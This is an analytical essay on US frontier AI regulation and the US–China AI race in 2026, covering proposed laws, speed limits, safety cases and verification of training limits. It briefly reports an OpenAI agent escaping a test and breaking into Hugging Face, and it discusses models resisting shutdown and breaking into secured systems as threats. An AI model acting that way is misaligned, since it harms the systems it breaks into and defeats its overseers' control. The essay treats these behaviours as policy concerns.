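In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

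No legislature could have acted so quickly. But Congress wrote export controls to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, not to make AI safe. They could cut off access to a finished model, but they include no safety test that the model could pass to have access restored. They are also poorly suited to supervising how a developer trains a model or uses it internally.

Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The FAA also acts quickly when it issues an emergency directive for aircraft, but it publishes the directive, tells every operator what to fix, and acts under a statute meant for that purpose. A developer watching the June negotiations from outside would have learned little about what officials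 would want from its next model.

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht also criticizes these improvised restrictions for giving the executive branch more control, since officials often half-reverse them but some part usually remains. He expects governments to take control of dangerous AI in some form, so he wants arrangements that also distribute power.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the opposite weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The FTC might bring a deception case against a signatory that misled the public about its compliance, but that sanction is narrow. The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs move, and in Gan's model, audits without such a limit lead labs to move faster.

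Earlier federal testing was also voluntary. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that the government's AI testing centre works through agreements that developers choose to sign. She objects that a review has little value as oversight if officials can't act on what they find.

### What the proposals would limit

Proposed federal laws differ in whether they regulate what developers disclose, release or do internally, or how fast they advance.

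| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | How it would be updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure; in an emergency also development, release and internal use | Commerce Department | Officials can move some thresholds |
| Amodei's five principles | Disclosure, training, release, internal use and speed | A qualified agency, helped by licensed testers | The agency extends the wait and applies capability thresholds |
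| Safety-case regime | Release, and further development if the argument fails | Outside auditors | Each new model needs a new argument |
| Industry body like FINRA | Probably release, through common testing standards | The industry, ideally under an agency | The body rewrites its own rules |
| New expert agency | Disclosure and release, plus data use and market power | The agency | Ordinary rulemaking |
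| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development for now | Congress | New legislation; the pause ends once a federal agency is in place |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend even internal use of a model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By the time officials could show such a risk, a model might already have escaped. thezvi adds that one appointed official would be responsible for enforcement. If that official did nothing, the states could not step in.

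### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wanted outside tests and a power to block release, limited to four kinds of risk and with protection against political favouritism. By November he also wanted the law to cover training and internal use. His views changed a great deal in five months, which is a reason to give an agency power to update the rules.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the November version, under which developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine the model, and officials could stop a training run as well as a release. Embedded evaluators would check on site that safety practices operate as described, much as bank examiners do. A developer whose model reached a capability threshold would need matching safeguards before going further. Amodei prefers such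 thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward developers for making their models safer. Parekh thinks the package comes close to requiring a licence to train, and considers this its most far-reaching part.

The remaining principle is the speed limit, under which a developer that builds a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later frontier models more capable. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a qualified agency could extend this period considerably. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he compared the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days.

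How much the waiting period would slow a developer depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose building the next model would take 180 days with the current model's help. The developer would keep using the current model during the wait, then use the new one to speed up the remaining work.

| How much the new model speeds up research | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
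| 1.5 times | 120 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait delays the developer by only a month if the speed-up is modest, but it turns 18 days into more than three months if the speed-up is tenfold. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is only somewhat helpful to researchers, but a large one if recursive self-improvement takes off, which is when people would most need the time.

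Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, still considers the proposed waits "too fast" and objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The example supports him, because with a tenfold speed-up and a 90-day wait, the developer finishes in 99 days instead of 180, which is still almost twice as fast as before. Amodei answers that the agency could lengthen the wait. This is reasonable if the agency has good evidence and enough independence to use it, but neither exists yet.

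Enforcement could also be difficult. A developer might make several small improvements so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last, much as it might split a model to stay below a computing threshold. Officials would need to know which model each research team was using, which an embedded evaluator could check but a regulator who sees only released products could not.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was a draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that it would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, one of the weaknesses in Boeing's case.

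Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Amodei now says any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, and that getting his principles passed into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which somebody writes the bill the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports the bill.

### Asking developers to prove safety

Under a safety-case regime, a developer would have to argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would stop until it had dealt with their concerns. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as foreign regulators put it on Boeing when they grounded the 737 MAX.

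The AI Futures Project opposes this idea for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that checking models before release would come too late. A developer can also cause harm without releasing anything, for example if thieves steal its research. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

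His other main objection is that nobody knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval." The same problem affects Amodei's thresholds, since an agency would have to judge whether safeguards matched a model's abilities.

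The timing problem is easier to fix. A law could require the argument before training or internal use, as OpenAI already does for some of its riskier training runs. The problem of proof is more serious. If nobody can make a convincing case, the auditors should in principle refuse approval and development should stop. Whether they would do so depends on who hires them and whether a regulator would support them when a company stood to lose billions.

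The AI Futures Project's own proposals aim instead at pacing, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a given level of capability. Such a limit would apply before a dangerous model existed. They call their ideas tentative and wrote them up after most of a week of brainstorming.

### An industry body or a public agency

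In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

Self-regulation is attractive because industry experts understand the models and could revise their standards without waiting for Congress. But FINRA enforces federal securities law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves and oversees its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, an advocacy group, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. The nuclear industry's self-policing also seems to have worked better with a regulator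 that could close a plant.

A public agency could also help with the antitrust problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court shielded the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC supervised them. An industry body that limited the pace of AI on its own authority would have no such protection.

Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency. They argue that officials keep stretching old laws to cover new technology, which they call "regulatory debt". They also argue that a law about a few frontier developers would not address older problems with data and market power. Their agency would require safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and promote competition.

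Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, objects to a licensing agency in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one body could understand every risk from such a general technology, and thinks both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would rather have private organisations verify safety claims. The NRC's recent history supports his worry about politics, since one executive order was enough to start a rewrite of its rules. But the government used concentrated power over AI in June 2026 without a licensing agency. A statute could at least specify when officials may use that power and give companies a way to appeal.

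Incumbents could capture regulation under any of these arrangements, and AI Central makes the common complaint that only large developers can afford to comply. Legislators can reduce this danger by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. SB 53 does this with a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would apply full licensing only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. This protects most start-ups, but a small developer that trained a highly dangerous model might escape the strictest duties. A capability threshold would cover that developer, but it would protect newcomers less.

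### The Sanders–Casar ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public. Sanders argued that merely slowing development would not be enough.

According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. If the definition is read to require only some of these abilities rather than all of them, the bill could ban products that people use today, because existing models already speed up research and have broken into secured systems.

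Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The ban would apply to all American developers but not to Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues reply that limits on American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have less valuable research to steal and weaker American models to learn from by distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). This would slow Chinese companies only while they remain behind.

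A permanent ban would also stay in force after researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, until Congress passed another law, and old rules often outlast the reasons for them. The bill's supporters could answer that the loss from waiting is small compared with a mistake nobody can undo. That answer is stronger for the ban than for the pause, which would also delay work that is much less dangerous.

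### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto bills until January 2029. Democrats would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

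The House can investigate without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. In January the same members will take over committees that can subpoena documents and witnesses. They could then obtain some of the information that the Hugging Face incident showed to be missing, without a new law.

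Congress is now much less likely to override stronger state laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to set a federal minimum that states can exceed, with audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

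Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin thinks large majorities in both parties might support better protection for model weights, and possibly whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a duty to be able to shut a system down. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. A waiting period or a ban would be much harder to pass this way, because either would directly slow the industry he has promised not to stifle.

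State legislatures face neither the filibuster nor Trump's veto. According to Parekh, Amodei intends his principles to apply to state laws too. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could therefore adopt a waiting period before Congress does. But the Justice Department's task force would probably challenge it in court.

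## The United States and China: would the country that slows down fall behind?

President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and Dario Amodei wants a law that could stop a training run, but both think China limits how much the United States can slow down. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September 2026 and named China as the main threat to an American victory, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

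People who think a slowdown would put the United States behind argue that AI will transform armies and economies, so the country with the best models will be the most powerful. They expect China to keep going whatever the United States does, so any American rule that delays development would shift some of that power to an authoritarian rival. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it essential to keep a "decisive lead in the AI race", AEI reports. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who expects the side with the best models and infrastructure to win "the 21st century". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

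Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a more moderate version of the argument from Amodei, who thinks democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead. If democracies slowed down any more than that, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The argument has long been convenient for companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. Sacks himself pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's chip sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every month counts. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but it is a good reason to check the numbers.

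### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It finds that the gap averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap might have been widening towards nine months by late November.

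All these figures probably understate the American lead, because they are based on when models are released. American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For example, Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which a comparison of release dates would miss. To account for this delay, a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to Epoch's figure.

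Some reports make the lead look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) describes a Stanford report that put the gap at 2.7%, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. On the usual scale for such scores, a gap of this size means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how many months China needs to catch up.

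### How much China gains by following

A seven-month lead would disappear in seven months if the United States stopped and China carried on at the same pace. But China moves at that pace partly because it is following the United States.

As ChinaTalk explains, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.

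A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months. Distillation moves Chinese labs forward by 6.5 months, the same gain they would get from two doublings, or four times as many chips. That leaves the United States with a fourfold advantage and a lead of 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

Distillation takes much less computing than training by trial and error, because the new model learns from a stronger model's recorded answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger one. Both models belonged to the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months.

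ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs save more than 6.5 months by following American ones. They can also buy specialised training material more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price, and they hear which techniques worked. Some may steal secrets. Epoch AI notes that a breakthrough can spread just because other labs learn that it is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

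The estimate is also open to doubt. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, so message counts are a crude measure of benefit. Saif Khan also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written policy proposals for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate is hardly an independent check.

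The 13-month figure is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At the faster rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about eight months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold computing advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a sixteenfold advantage would mean a lead of up to about two and a half years.

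### Two ways of slowing down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that we should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk considers two policies. One restricts what developers can use to build models, such as computing power or automated research. The other lets them keep building but makes them wait longer before release. ChinaTalk concludes that the first would cost part of the lead but probably not all of it, while the second would probably preserve the lead and might widen it.

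The table is a rough illustration of why, using the Institute for Progress figures.

| American policy | What happens to Chinese copying | Gap between the best models in the labs | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closes half the gap | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Labs give up half their computing power | Still closes half the gap | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Labs give up half their computing power | Still worth four times the chips | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
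| Labs hold models for six more months | Chinese progress slips by six months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Labs hold models for six more months | Chinese progress doesn't slip | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

If American labs gave up half their computing power, they would lose one doubling, and the lead before copying would fall from 13 months to 9.75. The loss wouldn't grow as long as computing power then increased at the same rate in both countries. A freeze would be more dangerous, because China would gain another 3.25 months each time its own computing power doubled.

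Delaying the release of American models doesn't slow American research. But it leaves Chinese labs copying older models, which may set back their progress by almost as much as the delay. In that case, the gap between the two countries' best internal models widens, while the gap between their public models stays the same because both countries release later.

On these figures, if the United States stopped completely, Chinese labs would draw level after about 6.5 months. They would then have nobody to copy, and since they would need 13 months to reach that level with their own computing power, they would move ahead only after 13 months. This suggests that Amodei's limit is looser than the measured lead, although a lab that copies a model and then trains it further could overtake sooner. Someone who fears a Chinese military advantage might also think it bad enough for Chinese labs to draw level.

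Amodei's proposed waiting period is a limit on methods. In the earlier worked example, a 90-day wait delayed the next model by a month if the current one sped up research by half, but by 81 days if it sped up research tenfold. If China were not delayed at all, a seven-month US lead would cover seven of the one-month delays but fewer than three of the 81-day delays. So the argument that the United States would fall behind by slowing down is strongest when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when a speed limit would be most valuable for safety.

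### Theft, chips and blocks on copying

Theft could reverse the result for release delays. A spy who steals the weights of an unreleased model doesn't have to wait for its release, so Chinese progress might not slow at all. A longer delay also gives spies more time to steal the model from the lab, so the policy depends on good security.

Faster chip supply to China would hurt the United States under either policy. If Chinese labs doubled their computing power relative to American labs, they would gain as much as if American labs gave up half of theirs. If both happened, the American lead would fall to between zero and 3.3 months.

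For now, the United States and its allies have considerable control over that supply. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States also restricts exports of the best AI chips and, since December 2024, of the fast memory they need. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects two-thirds of Chinese AI computing to run on American chips by the end of 2027.

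Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off, and licensed chips were still not shipping in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Smugglers have disguised Nvidia chips with made-up brand names, but Chinese companies get the most chips by renting them in other countries, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

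Export controls may also push China to make more of its own chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei's chips were still behind Nvidia's but catching up. The AI Futures Project judged that Chinese production would not grow quickly enough to matter by 2027.

Effective blocks on distillation would make it safer for the United States to slow its own research but weaken its ability to slow China's. The American lead would grow to about 13 months, and American labs could then give up half their computing power and still be 9.75 months ahead, further than they are now. But delaying releases would no longer slow Chinese labs, because the blocks would already have stopped them from copying American models.

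Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can see the changes it makes to their software, and ChinaTalk notes that Chinese labs could train on those changes. Some Chinese companies may also stop copying by choice. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, bars his AI lab from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying can help a lab catch up but can hardly put it ahead.

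### Is a short lead worth giving up safety rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts that AI matters for national security but thinks deregulation doesn't improve it, partly because leads vanish quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that a country without rules exposes itself to hackers, biological weapons and eventually AI it can't control. If every country deregulates to win, each gives up its own protection and none gains a lasting advantage.

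The best reply is that a short lead could still be decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation lets China lock in American gains just as AI nears that point. Sacks agrees with Abiri that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States can't spare a month. The lead may be short partly because of policy. Anthropic claims that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

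This reply is persuasive against a rule that would halt American training for a year, but much weaker against disclosure, security requirements and safety tests, which take little time. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the rules that American safety advocates were proposing in 2025, most of which involved developers publishing policies, protecting whistleblowers and testing for dangerous abilities. Abiri's evidence supports these lighter rules better than it supports a ban on training. He draws on research about environmental rules, which can make companies more inventive, and it is hard to see how a ban would do that.

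Supporters of the race argument also need to say how large a lead would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Without a target, waiting for a larger lead can postpone a rule indefinitely. Qian also rejects several supposed Chinese advantages cited as reasons to worry about falling behind. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

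The race argument's first step, that the best models bring the most power, is also open to doubt. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of following closely and putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. Kyle Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese national programmes aim to integrate AI into manufacturing, healthcare and government services. If putting AI to use matters more than a few months' lead in capability, a country that slows frontier research loses less than Sacks assumes. If recursive self-improvement takes off, it may lose more. Much of the argument about China stems from this disagreement.

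### What China requires of its own companies

China regulated AI services before the United States or the European Union did, though people who make the race argument often assume that it places no limits on its AI companies. Rules it adopted in 2021 cover algorithms that recommend content, and rules from 2022 cover synthetic images, audio and video. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for generative AI. The final version took effect four months later, on 15 August. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from draft to adoption.

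Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information, remove illegal content and label synthetic images and video. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a label that people can notice and another hidden in the file.

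Officials could act quickly because agencies issued the measures without a new law. Officials also softened the measures within those four months. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. But many of the rules serve censorship, such as the requirement that services uphold "core socialist values". The measures also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese lab could train a dangerous model for internal use without breaking them.

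The rules show that Beijing will accept some commercial cost to control AI, as it did when it restricted carmakers' claims about driver assistance, but not that it would slow frontier research while behind. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks it would not. In Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), he says that China's priority in earlier talks was catching up, and that it had little interest in negotiating on shared risks.

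### The talks of 2026

After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but the two sides signed nothing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead".

In September Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, and they agreed to set up a US–China AI Dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as the first such dialogue between the two countries, though McGuire says the Biden administration had already held one. The United States proposed that each country notify the other about certain events. But on the day he met Xi in Washington, Trump ruled out limits on development, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Xi called for AI to remain under human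 control, according to *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and said the next exchange would be by November. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks mentions continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse. These commitments do not limit what either country may train or release. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had expected a hotline, said its value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

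An incident channel could still be useful. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for a state attack. A quick explanation from the American government could prevent retaliation, but only if the government already knew what had happened.

Trump later said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China, but KSL reports that he did not specify what they were. He may have meant the incident channel or something more. Until either government publishes terms, his statement is weak evidence that the two countries have agreed on a common rule.

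### Checking a limit on training

An agreement to limit AI training would be harder to verify than the ozone treaty, because a training run releases nothing that another country can measure.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips were. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could record each one as it left the factory, and satellites can spot large data centres. But an agreement would also have to cover smuggled chips that appear on no official list, and computing that companies rent abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and carry it home.

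Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of training, makes this harder because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks rather like ordinary use. Chips could record summaries of their work, so that inspectors could rerun a sample and check whether it matched what the company had declared. Inspectors would have to do this without learning the company's secrets, and each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

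In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments speed up work on verification technology for countries that distrust each other. The technology would also have to catch violations quickly. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years before outsiders exposed it, but a country that cheated on a limit on AI training might need only months to take the lead.

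Waiting to negotiate makes verification harder. MIRI expects the computing needed for a given capability to fall about twentyfold over the next year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 5,000 in a year and 250 in two, and inspectors would have to watch far more sites. Thresholds would also go out of date, since a model that just reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations today would need only 5 × 10^24 a year later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The United States may also lose bargaining power. It can offer or withhold access to its chips, much as members of the ozone treaty could with trade, but that access matters less as China makes more of its own chips.

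A pause can have a similar problem if companies keep buying chips during it. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, labs that stop training for a year will restart with four times as much. By the Institute for Progress conversion, that is worth about 6.5 months of progress, so labs could quickly recover more than half of the lost year. To prevent this, an agreement would have to limit the growth of computing power during the pause or let labs return to full scale only gradually.
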